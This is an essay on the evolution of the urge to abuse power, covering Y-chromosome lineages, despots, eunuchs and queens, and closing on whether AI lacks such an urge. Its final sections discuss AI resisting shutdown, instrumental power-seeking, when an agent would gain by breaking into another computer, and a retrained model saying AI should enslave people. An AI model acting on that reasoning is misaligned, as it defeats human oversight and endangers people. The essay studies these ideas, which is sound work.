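A founder's lineage reaches 16 million men after *n* generations if each man has, on average, 16,000,000^(1/*n*) sons who grow up. The average includes men who have no sons. The table assumes generations of 30 years.

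| Starting point | Generations | Sons per man needed |
|---|---|---|
| One founder in Genghis's time | 27 | 1.85 |
| One founder 1,000 years ago | 33 | 1.65 |
| One founder 2,500 years ago | 83 | 1.22 |

The world's population has grown about sixteenfold since 1200, so even an average male lineage would have grown, at about 1.11 sons per man per generation. If Genghis founded the cluster, his male-line descendants had two-thirds more sons than other men for 800 years. If the founder lived 2,500 years ago, the average was about 1.05 sons per man, and the lineage needed an advantage of only about a sixth. That is not much more than the expected advantage of a moderately high-status man in the small societies von Rueden and Jaeggi studied.

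If men averaged 1.22 sons each, the older lineage would also have had about 70,000 men by Genghis's time, after 56 generations. The real growth was surely less steady, but Wei and colleagues did not need an exceptionally prolific founder to explain the cluster's spread, because tens of thousands of ordinary men could have taken it across Asia with the Mongol armies.

Some branches, however, must have grown about as fast as Zerjal and colleagues supposed the whole cluster had. The Kerey tribe has more than 350,000 members in Kazakhstan, about 175,000 of them male. In one sample, 77 per cent of Kerey men belonged to the star cluster, which would make about 135,000 men. If they all descend from one man who lived 700 years ago, the men in his lineage must have averaged about 1.7 sons each. The Kerey were not the ruling clan, so a lineage can apparently grow this fast without producing emperors.

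### Rank that sons inherit

One man's harem cannot explain growth on this scale. Suppose a ruler has 100 sons, but his male descendants have only as many sons as other men. Suppose another man has two sons, but he founds a dynasty in which every generation has many more sons than average. The table compares the two male lines after 27 generations.

| Founder's sons | Sons per man afterwards | Living men in the lineage |
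|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | About 1,500 |
| 2 | 1.85 | About 18 million |
| 100 | 1.59 | About 17 million |

The first ruler's many sons give his lineage a large head start, but they don't make it grow faster than other lineages in later generations. Even if he had 100 sons, his descendants would have to average 1.59 sons each for the lineage to reach the size of the star cluster. The geneticist Mark Jobling told ZME Science that "lots of men have lots of sons, by chance," but that it is unusual for those sons to have a high chance of having many sons themselves.

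Inherited rank could provide that chance. The New York Times' *A Prolific Genghis Khan, It Seems, Helped People the World* cites a historian's report that Jochi had 40 sons. It also quotes the Persian historian Juvaini, who wrote in about 1260 that more than 20,000 members of Genghis's family were living in wealth. Juvaini served the Mongols, so he had reason to exaggerate. But if 1,000 of these people were men in the male line, the lineage would have needed an average of only 1.47 sons per man since then to reach 16 million.

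Ghalichi, Seidualy and colleagues (2026) propose in *Ancient DNA reveals elite dynastic rule among Iron Age Eurasian Steppe nomads* that steppe families may have passed on rank long before the Mongols. Where rank is inherited, a lineage's fast growth is weak evidence of what most men in it were like. A prince's younger son could have several wives because his grandfather won a war, even if the son had no desire to rule.

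After the paper on Genghis, geneticists attributed two other common lineages to famous dynasties. In 2005 Yali Xue and colleagues found one in 3.3 per cent of the men they sampled in East Asia. They dated its common ancestor to about 600 years ago and suggested that the nobility of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, had spread it. The nobles descended from Giocangga, who died in 1582 and whose grandson Nurhaci founded the Manchu state.

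Ten years later, Shi Yan and colleagues tested seven men who claimed to belong to the Qing imperial family. Three of them, including two with full family records, had closely matching Y chromosomes of a rare type that differed from the lineage Xue and colleagues had described. The sample was tiny, but documented descendants are better evidence than a match between a lineage's range and a dynasty's territory. The imperial family's Y chromosome seems to have stayed rare even though the dynasty lasted nearly three centuries.

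The Irish case began with better evidence. In 2006 Laoise Moore and colleagues found a lineage carried by about one in five men in northwestern Ireland. It was especially common among men with surnames traditionally linked to the Uí Néill, a dynasty supposedly descended from the fifth-century king Niall of the Nine Hostages. Because Irish surnames usually pass from father to son, the researchers could compare supposed descendants with other men in Ireland. The result supports a connection between the lineage and the dynasty, but doesn't establish that Niall existed, and he may be legendary.

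Later estimates from sequencing tend to put the common ancestor of this lineage closer to 2,000 years ago, several centuries before Niall. Moore and colleagues' date had a margin of error wide enough to include an ancestor that early. As with the star cluster, a ruling family may have belonged to an already widespread lineage and enlarged one branch of it.

In 2015 Patricia Balaresque, Jobling and colleagues searched the Y chromosomes of 5,321 Asian men for any common patterns, instead of starting with one unusual lineage. They found 11 clusters, including the supposed Mongol and Qing lineages. The clusters began to grow between about 2100 BCE and 1100 CE, among farmers as well as herders. The most recent were almost entirely among nomadic herders, perhaps because horses helped men and their sons spread over long distances.

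Zerjal and colleagues argued that if the star cluster had spread through a general expansion of the population, other lineages should show the same pattern, and they found none that did. *Ancient Components and Recent Expansion in the Eurasian Heartland* has since weakened this argument by reporting that many smaller Central Asian lineages grew during the past thousand years. These may all have grown less than the star cluster, but it was evidently not the only lineage to expand.

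A Y chromosome can become common through the growth of a clan, even without a prolific ruler. *Genetic genealogy of Y-chromosome in the Zhetiru tribe of the Kazakh population* reports that 83 per cent of men in the Teleu clan belong to one lineage, 59 per cent in the Kereit clan to a second and 55 per cent in the Kerderi clan to a third. Kazakh men belong to their father's clan, so whatever helps a clan to grow, such as good pasture or powerful allies, also spreads its most common Y chromosome. A geneticist who sees only how common the chromosome is could easily mistake a lucky clan for the descendants of a great conqueror.

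### The loss of male lineages several thousand years ago

In 2015 Monika Karmin and colleagues compared 456 Y chromosomes from around the world with DNA that people inherit only from their mothers. The comparison suggested that the number of male lineages shrank sharply several thousand years ago, while the number of female lineages did not. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018), in *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups*, date this bottleneck to between 7,000 and 5,000 years ago and report signs of it in Africa, Europe and Asia.

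Karmin and colleagues estimated effective population size. For men, this is the number in a population that would lose lineages at the observed rate if every man had the same chance of having sons, not a count of people. At the lowest point, the estimate for women was about 17 times the estimate for men. News reports took this to mean that only one man had children for every 17 women who did.

If reproductive success did not run in families, a ratio of 17 would require about one man in 18 to father everyone's children, generation after generation. Each of these men would have 18 sons and 18 daughters, and the other 17 men would have none. Ross and colleagues found nothing close to this in the 90 societies they studied. The first states were also only just appearing at the end of the period, so kings with harems cannot have caused a bottleneck on three continents.

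Zeng and colleagues explain the post-Neolithic drop in Y-chromosome diversity by competition between clans of men related through their fathers. Suppose ten clans of 100 men each have their own Y chromosome, and wars destroy five clans. Half the male lineages are gone, even if every man in the surviving clans has the same number of sons. If the same 500 deaths were spread evenly over all ten clans, each lineage would lose half its men but none would disappear.

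Female lineages would survive such wars much better. Women usually marry into these clans from outside, so each clan contains many female lineages, and a lineage lost from one clan is likely to survive in others. Victors may also spare or capture the women of a defeated clan.

*Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* (2024) shows that wars may not be necessary to explain the bottleneck. In its model, some clans have more children than others for several generations, and large clans split in two along lines of descent. For example, a clan of 100 men might descend from two brothers, 50 from each. If the clan split at random, both new clans would include descendants of both brothers. If it split by descent, each new clan would have the descendants of only one brother, and his line would disappear if that clan dwindled.

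Splitting therefore sorts men into groups of ever closer relatives, and whole lineages then disappear because some groups grow more than others. The model does not require anyone to be killed or any man to have a harem. A clan might grow because it has more cattle, or because its neighbours are more willing to give it wives.

The paper attributes the change to the spread of farming and herding, which gave men property to pass to their sons and encouraged sons to live near their fathers. The theory is consistent with the long delay between the start of farming in the Near East and the bottleneck, because clans need many generations to lose their variety of Y chromosomes and may have become common only after herding and farming made families richer.

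Both explanations assume that men lived in groups of male relatives, and ancient DNA supports this. At many burial sites from the period, mostly in Europe, the men are more closely related to each other than the women are. To choose between war and peaceful growth, researchers would need other evidence, such as how often skeletons have fatal wounds and whether all the men in a settlement disappear at once. The cause could easily have been war in some places and peaceful growth in others.

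The Y-chromosome bottleneck could have come from clan wars or from peaceful growth, and neither explanation requires despotism. In clan wars, selection might have favoured men who fought loyally beside their relatives, which is different from wanting to rule them. If peaceful growth was the cause, being born into the right clan mattered more than ambition.

### Why a successful lineage is not a gene for power

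Any inherited tendency to seek power is unlikely to come from the Y chromosome. According to McGill University, the Y has only 63 genes, while the longest chromosome has nearly 2,000. Women have no Y chromosome, yet many seek power. Genes that affect ambition are probably spread across the chromosomes that people inherit from both parents, so they do not stay with a male lineage.

Zerjal and colleagues estimated that, in the simplest models, the founder of the star cluster would also be the source of about 4 per cent of the region's ordinary chromosomes. This would be right if 8 per cent of the population were his own children, each with half of their ordinary chromosomes from him. But the lineage grew over dozens of generations, and mothers supplied half of the children's genes in each one.

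Suppose the men of a lineage have 1.36 times as many sons and daughters as other men and always marry outside the lineage. The founder passes his copy of a given gene to half of his children. The number of men in the lineage who carry that copy is then multiplied by 1.36 × ½, or 0.68, each generation, so the copy soon vanishes from the lineage. Daughters take copies into other families, where those copies spread no faster than anyone else's.

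Over all generations, the daughters' copies add up to 0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ and so on, or about 2.1, compared with 1 for an ordinary man. After 34 generations, the founder's Y chromosome has about 35,000 times its original share, but his other genes have only about twice theirs.

An extremely prolific ruler with a harem can leave many copies of the genes outside his Y chromosome but only a small male lineage. If he has 100 sons and 100 daughters, about 100 of them carry his copy of any given gene, and that number stays roughly the same in later generations if his descendants reproduce like everyone else. A long dynasty, by contrast, can leave millions of men who carry its founder's Y chromosome but almost none of his other genes.

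Even the ruler's 100 copies are not evidence of selection for ambition, because his genes for blood type and ear shape would spread just as much. The best test of whether a gene for ambition gave men more children would be to compare brothers, who inherit the same rank but not all the same genes. Y chromosomes cannot be used for this comparison because brothers carry the same one.

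## Whether the evolved motive is a motive to abuse power

If selection did change how people feel about power, exactly what it changed would matter a great deal to anyone living under a chief. A chief who wants his neighbours' respect would probably rule more generously than one who enjoys frightening them.

There are four main candidates for the evolved motive. People may have evolved to want status, and seek power because it brings status. They may have evolved to want mates and to favour their relatives, in which case power merely removes obstacles to those aims. They may enjoy dominating others for its own sake. Or they may have a response that lies dormant until they gain power and then makes them want to keep and exploit it.

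| Evolved motive | Before he has power | Once he rules | When he would give power up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Works for respect, by force or by being useful | Treats subjects well or badly, depending on what people admire | When resigning brings him more honour |
| Mates and kin | Wants partners and helps relatives as far as he can | Takes women and wealth and promotes relatives, until someone stops him | When he can keep these benefits without office |
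| Dominance | Bullies anyone weaker | Humiliates and harms people even at some cost to himself | Hardly ever |
| Dormant response | May be modest and sincere | Changes, and finds reasons why he deserves more | Easily at first, with difficulty later |

If an urge to abuse power means a motive triggered by having power, only the dormant response fits exactly. A love of dominance could be just as bad for subjects, but it should show early, so people might keep such a man out of office. The other two motives lead to abuse only in some circumstances. One person could easily have several of these motives at once.

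### The sincere revolutionary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued for a dormant response in a 2008 essay. He begins by saying that nobody will support a would-be chief who admits he wants to rule so that he can take more wives and give his children more meat. The man could lie, but people are imperfect liars, and his voice may give him away.

A man who honestly believes that the old leaders are corrupt, and that the tribe needs him to replace them, has nothing to hide. Yudkowsky proposes that selection favoured such men if their feelings changed after they won. The new chief enjoys power and tries to keep it. He feels that his work has earned him many wives and that his children deserve more help than other people's.

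To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in ten sincere rebels gains power but only one in 25 schemers does, because the other 24 give themselves away. Suppose also that a chief who exploits his position has 12 children, an honest chief has five, and everyone else has four.

| Type of man | Chance of power | Average children | Average if the camp punishes exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
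| Sincere, and stays honest | 10 per cent | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Schemes from the start | 4 per cent | 4.32 | 3.96 |
| Sincere, then exploits power | 10 per cent | 4.80 | 3.90 |

The man who changes does best, because he is as convincing as the honest man and gains as much from ruling as the schemer. If the camp kills or expels exploitative chiefs, so that they average only three children (last column), the honest man does best.

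Yudkowsky's revolutionary acts on his feelings as they arise and has no plan, even an unconscious one, to abuse power. Tooby and Cosmides similarly describe people as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. The revolutionary has these feelings because earlier rebels took power, abused it and left many descendants. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why idealistic rebels so often come to resemble the rulers they overthrew. He guesses that most of the original Communist revolutionaries sincerely wanted to help the workers.

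He admits that forager equality is a serious difficulty. He first had the idea in about 1995, before he knew that foragers tend to be more egalitarian than farmers, and he accepts that it would need restating to fit the kinds of power that exist in forager bands. But he adds that people do enjoy power over others, and asks critics for a better evolutionary explanation of this.

The lack of a better explanation is weak evidence for this one. To get around the difficulty, one reader suggested that people evolved to make the most of small advantages and overreact to large ones. A forager might occasionally have controlled the division of a carcass or led a raid. That would be enough for selection to favour taking a little extra when nobody objected, but hardly enough for it to favour a complicated change of character after a successful revolution.

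The young rebel's ignorance of his future feelings is also weak evidence of design. A person who has never tasted alcohol cannot foresee how much he will like it, but nobody thinks that selection favored this ignorance. Symons's demand for a specified mechanism applies here too. Yudkowsky's account would be easier to test if he specified how much power triggers the response and whether the response fades when a person loses power.

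Yudkowsky also describes feeling the temptation himself. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and he was writing his own account. It occurred to him that he could tell only his side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would challenge him. The thought gave him a surge of pleasure, which faded after he sat still for a few minutes. However, he already believed that power has this effect, and the prospect of getting even is pleasant in any case.

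He concludes that people can resist the pull of power, which he considers less insidious than confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He points out that George Washington refused a crown without knowing any evolutionary psychology. But he warns against thinking that someone who has resisted temptation can safely become a wise tyrant. In his view, people who find ways to limit power deserve more praise than good kings.

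### Corruption without a special motive

One reader of the essay replied that ordinary learning could corrupt people just as well. Intelligent animals test what they can get away with, and trainers know that bored animals easily learn annoying games. A minor official who keeps visitors waiting without consequences may do it again tomorrow. He may be lazy, imitating his superiors, or curious about how far he can go.

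Another reader thought the explanation lay in morality itself, which he described as a way for people of roughly equal power to settle conflicts. Two farmers who want the same field have reason to compromise if either could hurt the other, but if one commands an army, he can just take it. This would be true of any two agents with conflicting aims, whatever their psychology.

Both explanations attribute the abuse of power to impunity rather than to an evolved response to power. They predict that powerful people will harm others for gain, but they do not predict cruelty that brings no gain. Gratuitous cruelty would therefore be evidence of a love of dominance. Such cruelty is hard to identify in a ruler, because terror that looks pointless may deter rivals.

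Wars provide clearer cases, because they give impunity to soldiers who hold no office. Rape has accompanied most wars, and how common it is depends partly on whether commanders authorise, tolerate or forbid it. This fits the idea that impunity lets men act on desires they already have. But soldiers have also raped men to humiliate them, and have killed women after raping them. A desire to dominate could explain those crimes, but a desire for mates does not.

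Another objection is that "power" can mean two things. Money, allies and tools help a person achieve almost any goal, so no special instinct is needed to explain why people want them. The same reasoning applies to instrumental power-seeking by AI. Pleasure in having other people at one's mercy does need a separate explanation. A politician's career is usually evidence that he wanted power, but not of which kind.

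Corrupt people may also be more likely to gain power, rather than being corrupted by it. Stalin outmanoeuvred Trotsky and other rivals partly because he was more ruthless, and he might have approved of labour camps long before he could build any. Yudkowsky replied that both processes happen everywhere. The distinction still matters, because better ways of choosing leaders could help a great deal if people differ in how corruptible they are. If everyone has the same dormant response to power, a country must rely more on limiting what its leaders can do.

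### Tyrants without harems

One reader named Hitler and Stalin as the hardest cases for the essay. Both had nearly unlimited power, but they seem to have used it mostly to gain more power and destroy supposed enemies. Hitler had no known children and married his long-term companion the day before they killed themselves. Stalin married twice and had three acknowledged children. Biographers also credit him with two sons by women he met in exile, when he was a revolutionary with no power.

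Stalin's treatment of his family was mixed. His son Vasily became a general in his mid-twenties, which looks like ordinary favouritism. But Stalin reportedly refused to exchange a captured German field marshal for his elder son Yakov, who died in a German camp. His police also shot his first wife's brother and the husband of his second wife's sister.

These two men are strong evidence that a ruler can abuse power on an enormous scale without wanting it mainly for mates or kin, but much weaker evidence about the other motives. Stalin's purges could reflect a love of dominance, a response triggered by having power, or a calculation that he was safer with his rivals dead. His belief in communism could also have led him to kill people without any special feeling about power.

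An evolutionary account can explain why some men seek power but ignore the sexual opportunities it brings. The anthropologist Melvin Konner says in *new papers and a legacy*, quoting the title of his 2022 paper, that history is not the same as evolution but is certainly not independent of it. In that paper he follows his teacher Irven DeVore in treating sexual selection as a theory of motivation. On this view, men want power because it brought their ancestors sexual opportunities, and they can still want it even if they ignore those opportunities. He gives Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter as examples of presidents who apparently stayed faithful to their wives.

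The reply is reasonable, but it makes rulers' private lives almost useless as a test of where the motive came from. Konner lists ten modern leaders he considers autocratic or leaning towards autocracy. Going by their Wikipedia entries, five had several marriages and affairs and five apparently did not. His theory fits both groups. If men seek power whether or not it brings them sex, then for practical purposes they have a separate motive for power, whatever its origin.

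He describes an independent will to power, which drives some people, usually men, to dominate others. As evidence he cites a 2020 study by Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, in which more than 1,800 academic experts rated the personalities of 157 political leaders. The 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies scored lower on agreeableness and emotional stability, and higher on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. But the experts already knew how these leaders had behaved in office, so the ratings cannot show whether power changed the leaders or they had always been like that.

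Konner argues that much of people's cruelty, obedience and will to power comes from the last ten or twelve thousand years, when conquerors killed men and took women. He relies on the spread of conquerors' Y chromosomes and on Betzig's work on harems. A Y chromosome can spread without its founder's other genes, so the Y-chromosome evidence does little to show whether cruelty spread too.

### Eunuchs and celibates

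The motives are easier to tell apart in officials who could not have children than in most kings. Roman and Chinese emperors often relied on eunuchs. In a 1963 article on the later Roman Empire, the historian Keith Hopkins attributed this reliance to the eunuchs' isolation. Most were foreigners and former slaves whom the aristocracy despised, so they depended on the emperor for everything.

Eutropius, a eunuch since childhood, dominated the eastern emperor Arcadius and became consul in 399 CE. The poet Claudian accused him of selling provinces to the highest bidder. Boys castrated before puberty usually grow up with little sexual desire, and in Eutropius's time slave dealers often took them far from their relatives. If power corrupted people only by letting them act on their desire for mates and their loyalty to kin, eunuchs like Eutropius should have been unusually honest.

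The evidence against Eutropius is poor, since Claudian wrote for Eutropius's chief political rival. A eunuch with many enemies and no family also had good reason to collect money and remove opponents to stay alive. So even if the accusations are true, the abuse of power by eunuchs is evidence that people don't abuse power only to gain mates or help kin, but it doesn't show whether the eunuchs were motivated by status, dominance or fear instead.

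The Chinese eunuch Wei Zhongxian is a more complicated case. He became a eunuch as an adult, so power could not bring him any more children, but he still pursued it. In the 1620s he had critics of his government tortured to death, accepted temples in his honour and obtained a dukedom for his nephew. The temples suggest a desire for status, and the dukedom suggests that he favoured his kin. The emperor he served, Tianqi, had inherited absolute power and a harem and could have had dozens of children, but he reputedly preferred carpentry to government and left power to others.

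A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had made a similar observation about kings in general, that men who fight their way to the top cling to power, while those born to it often leave the work to advisers. This pattern is hard to explain if power reliably triggers a dormant response in everyone. It fits better with the idea that ambitious people differ from others before they rule. But a bored heir may already have all the deference and comfort he wants, and he has never lacked them.

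Popes show that men who cannot marry may still favour their kin. They enriched and promoted their nephews so regularly that the practice gave us the word "nepotism", and Innocent XII banned much of it only in 1692. Some popes had children, and some "nephews" may have been sons. A newly elected pope also needed officials he could trust, so promoting a relative could be sensible politics. The evolved preference for kin is still the simplest explanation of why he trusted nephews in particular.

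### Women and political power

If men evolved to want power because it brought them wives, women should have had less reason to evolve the same desire. The behavioural ecologist Bobbi Low developed this argument in *Sex, Coalitions, and Politics in Preindustrial Societies* (Low 2016, first printed in 1992), proposing that male mammals evolved to use resources to get mates, and females to raise healthy young. Extra food could help a chief support more wives, but beyond a certain point it would do little to help his sister raise children.

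Low's *Women's lives there, here, then, now* reports that only men were political leaders in about 70 per cent of 93 societies, and that women held public power in nine. *Where are the matriarchies?* gives 88 per cent for the same survey, by the anthropologist Martin King Whyte, and *An Evolutionary Explanation for the Female Leadership Paradox* also gives about 88 per cent for non-industrial societies. The figures agree if the higher one excludes societies with no recorded answer. About 65 societies had only male leaders, which is 70 per cent of all 93 or 88 per cent of the 74 with information.

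The exceptions were more common where people trace descent through mothers, or through both lines for different purposes.

| Descent | Societies | Women in public office | Expected if descent made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through mothers, or double descent | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Other systems | 56 | 4 | 7 |

Low had predicted this. Where rank and property pass through women, a powerful mother can hand them to her son, who may then have more children. She gives the Ashanti of Ghana as an example. If descent made no difference, a contrast at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

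However, the result is based on only nine societies, four of them in Africa. Whyte coded the Bemba of southern Africa as having roughly equal leadership, but *Where are the matriarchies?* reports that Low doubted this, because Bemba women held power over women's affairs and otherwise had only informal influence. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that women who inherit land and live among their own relatives have the means to win office, even if they want it no more than women elsewhere.

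The rarity of women leaders is weak evidence of what women want, because men have usually kept them out. Children may also learn some of the difference in ambition between men and women. Low reports that societies teach sons to compete more than daughters, and that parents train boys to strive hardest where polygyny is common and there are few social ranks. But where women have more formal power within the kin group, parents teach daughters to be more aggressive.

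Queens who inherited their thrones are better evidence, because they did not need unusual ambition to gain power. In 2020 Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish compared queens and kings in Europe between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. Because how peaceful or troubled a country was might have affected whether it accepted a queen, they used accidents of birth, such as whether the previous monarch's first child was a boy, to reduce this bias. States went to war more under queens than under kings, and married queens were more likely than married kings to attack.

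Waging war is not necessarily an abuse of power, and a queen's husband or ministers may have pushed for it. Still, rulers can evidently use power aggressively without a man's desire for many mates. Wu Zetian, the only woman to rule China as emperor in her own name, used informers against her opponents and made her nephews princes. Favour to kin, dominance and a dormant response explain her case about equally well. Even a motive that selection favoured only in men could appear in women, because the sexes share nearly all their genes.

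### Rulers who gave power up

In 1782 an officer suggested in a letter that Washington become king, and Washington sharply rebuked him. Nobody formally offered him a crown. He resigned his command the next year and left the presidency in 1797. Yudkowsky treats him as a man who overcame temptation. One reader replied that Washington was old and childless, and that owning slaves already gave him anything a crown could, with less work and danger.

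Washington also gained enormous respect by resigning. In *Cincinnatus* (1984), the historian Garry Wills argued that he won power by showing that he was ready to give it up. We would expect this of someone who desired prestige, but not of someone who loved dominance. Yudkowsky's theory is compatible with the case because it allows that people can resist the evolved motive. To test the theory, a historian would need to know how often people in Washington's position resign, and whether they find resigning harder the longer they have ruled.

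Some rulers gave up their titles and kept their power, so counting resignations would not be enough. The Japanese emperor Shirakawa abdicated in favour of his young son in the 1080s and dominated the court until he died in 1129. In *Insei* (1976), the historian G. Cameron Hurst describes how retired emperors of this period built up the imperial family's wealth and influence. Shirakawa's career fits a man who wanted control and advantages for his descendants better than one who wanted mainly ceremonial honours.

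Clinging to office is ambiguous too. A tyrant who has made many enemies may refuse to step down because he is afraid, even if he no longer enjoys ruling. The Roman emperor Diocletian retired voluntarily in 305, and about ten years later one of his successors had Diocletian's wife and daughter killed.

### Power given at random

The best test of a dormant response is to give power to people who did not seek it. Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment randomly assigned college-age men to be guards or prisoners, and some of the guards soon became abusive. Random assignment means the guards were not crueller than the prisoners to begin with. But the experimenters encouraged the guards, so they may have been doing what they thought the experiment required.

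In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues ran a game in which leaders decided how much money they and their followers received. They varied how many followers and how many choices each leader had. Leaders with more power more often enriched themselves at the group's expense, and those who had scored high on honesty also became more selfish over time. This result is closer to what Yudkowsky describes. But a constant desire for money could produce part of it, if having more followers means there is more to take.

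Athens gave power to ordinary citizens on a much larger scale. In the fifth and fourth centuries BCE, it chose most officials by lot for one-year terms and audited their accounts when they left office. The Athenians evidently thought an average man might steal given the chance. But these precautions also make it hard to tell whether power gave officials a motive to abuse it, because anyone who expected an audit had good reason to behave honestly either way.

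## Whether AI lacks the urge and what follows if it does

Athens could choose its officials at random, but only from among people, whose motives had been shaped by natural selection. AI systems have no such evolutionary history. Developers start with a network of random numbers, adjust the numbers until the network predicts text well, and then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Several well-known scientists have concluded that such a system would have no urge to rule, however intelligent it became.

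### The case that AI lacks the urge

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He attributes history's megalomaniacal despots to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He thinks people who fear a robot takeover are picturing every intelligent system as an ambitious male.

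The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. They argue that intelligence and dominance need not go together, though people easily assume they do because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have more offspring. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate.

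*The Selfish Machine* applies this reasoning to the "gorilla problem", the worry that a superintelligent AI could have as much power over us as we have over gorillas. People and gorillas both evolved by natural selection. Two equally intelligent systems without that history might have completely different aims, or have none and do nothing.

Symons's point about complex adaptations strengthens the argument. Enjoying deference, noticing slights and judging whom it is safe to bully would require a lot of specialised mental machinery. In people, selection could have built it over many generations, because each improvement brought more children. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the same machinery appeared by accident in a network that predicts text.

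Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines", with no desire to dominate, is less secure. European queens went to war more often than kings did, and female spotted hyenas, which compete largely over food, dominate males. Competition for mates is therefore not the only process that can produce dominance, and a system that never competed for mates may have competed for something else.

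An AI without the evolved human urge for power would lack one cause of abuse, but it might still abuse power for another reason. If it overrode people's interests with impunity, it would be a despot in Betzig's sense, even if it took no pleasure in ruling.

### Power as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive, because it cannot win games while it is off. It would also have reason to acquire more computers, since these would help it play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay in existence, protect the goal from change and gather resources. Seeking power because it helps reach some other goal is called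 instrumental power-seeking.

Bostrom accepts Pinker's premise. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. But he disagrees with Pinker about what follows, because he thinks very different goals would still lead to some of the same behaviour.

One reader of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had spent years debating AI without showing that he knew this argument. But Pinker had answered a related worry in 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. The worry was that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, because nobody had told it to care about the people there. Pinker replied that such stories depend on engineers who can build an all-powerful machine but are foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and on a brilliant machine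 that misunderstands simple requests. He argued that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means.

The point about testing is reasonable, though it depends on how carefully companies test. The point about understanding conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between beliefs and desires. A swindler may understand what his victim wants and not care. Likewise, an AI could know that its developers would object to an action and take it anyway.

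Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of Bostrom's argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of situations, and its goal is a list of how much reward each situation gives. They define the power of a situation as how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, an ideal agent stays on. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be the better choice in 99 per cent of cases. The theorem extends this reasoning to more complicated worlds. Roughly, if one choice keeps open equivalents of all the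 outcomes another choice offers, plus others, then it is at least as good for most goals when the agent cares about the long run.

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice for its goal, which no trained model does. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed this assumption. The theorem also counts possible goals without accounting for how likely training is to produce each one. If developers reliably trained an agent to rank shutdown highest whenever they asked for it, the agent would have one of the six unusual goals and would switch off. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about how real models will behave, but it is good evidence against the claim that only an evolved instinct could give an agent reason to resist shutdown.

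The theorem also concerns an agent's options, not its control over people. Even an agent alone on an empty planet would keep its options open. People come to harm only if they are in the agent's way or own something it could use.

Seeking power can also be a bad way to reach a goal. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a task by ordinary means. Breaking into another computer would raise this to 95 per cent if nobody noticed, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone would notice and stop it. The break-in would therefore lower its overall chance to 85.5 per cent (0.9 × 95), so the agent does better to stay within its limits. But if the task is impossible by ordinary means and an unnoticed break-in offers a 20 per cent chance, breaking in raises its overall chance from zero to 18 per cent. An agent that cares only about the task should therefore be most likely to overstep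 when it has no legitimate way to succeed.

### Motives learned from human writing

An AI may have no evolutionary ancestors, but language models train on the writing of people who do, including politicians' memoirs, crime novels and stories about rebellious robots. To predict what a tyrant in a novel will say next, a model has to represent something of what tyrants want.

A model's ability to imitate people who seek power is not itself a desire for power, since a novelist can write a convincing tyrant without wanting to be one. But it could lead a system that never evolved to acquire an evolved human motive, or at least the behaviour that goes with it. Kitcher observed that behaviour can spread among people by imitation, without genetic change, and a model's training consists largely of imitation.

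In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention power or politics, but the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and its answers sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave people. OpenAI researchers later found patterns of activity inside the model that they associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how often the model gave such answers.

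These results support the idea that models learn characters as well as facts, and that narrow training can bring out a harmful one. They do not show that the model wanted to enslave anybody, since it only answered questions and had no power to use. A model with access to real systems could still do damage by playing such a character, whether or not it had any desires.

The same writing also contains a lot of kindness, and most of the people who wrote it never ruled anyone. Developers also train models to behave like a particular character, usually a helpful and honest one. A model's character therefore depends on which parts of human writing its training strengthens.

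### Training and markets as selection

Zador and LeCun write that AI systems did not pass through natural selection and so did not need a survival instinct. But their training is something like selection. A model tries a task, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Behaviour persists because it raised scores, much as an adaptation exists because it raised reproductive success.

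Training of this kind, however, selects for high scores rather than offspring, so it gives a model no reason to care about mates or relatives. This supports Pinker as far as harems are concerned, but training could still produce tendencies that developers did not intend. If models earn higher scores by continuing to try after they should have stopped, training will strengthen persistence, including against obstacles that people put there on purpose.

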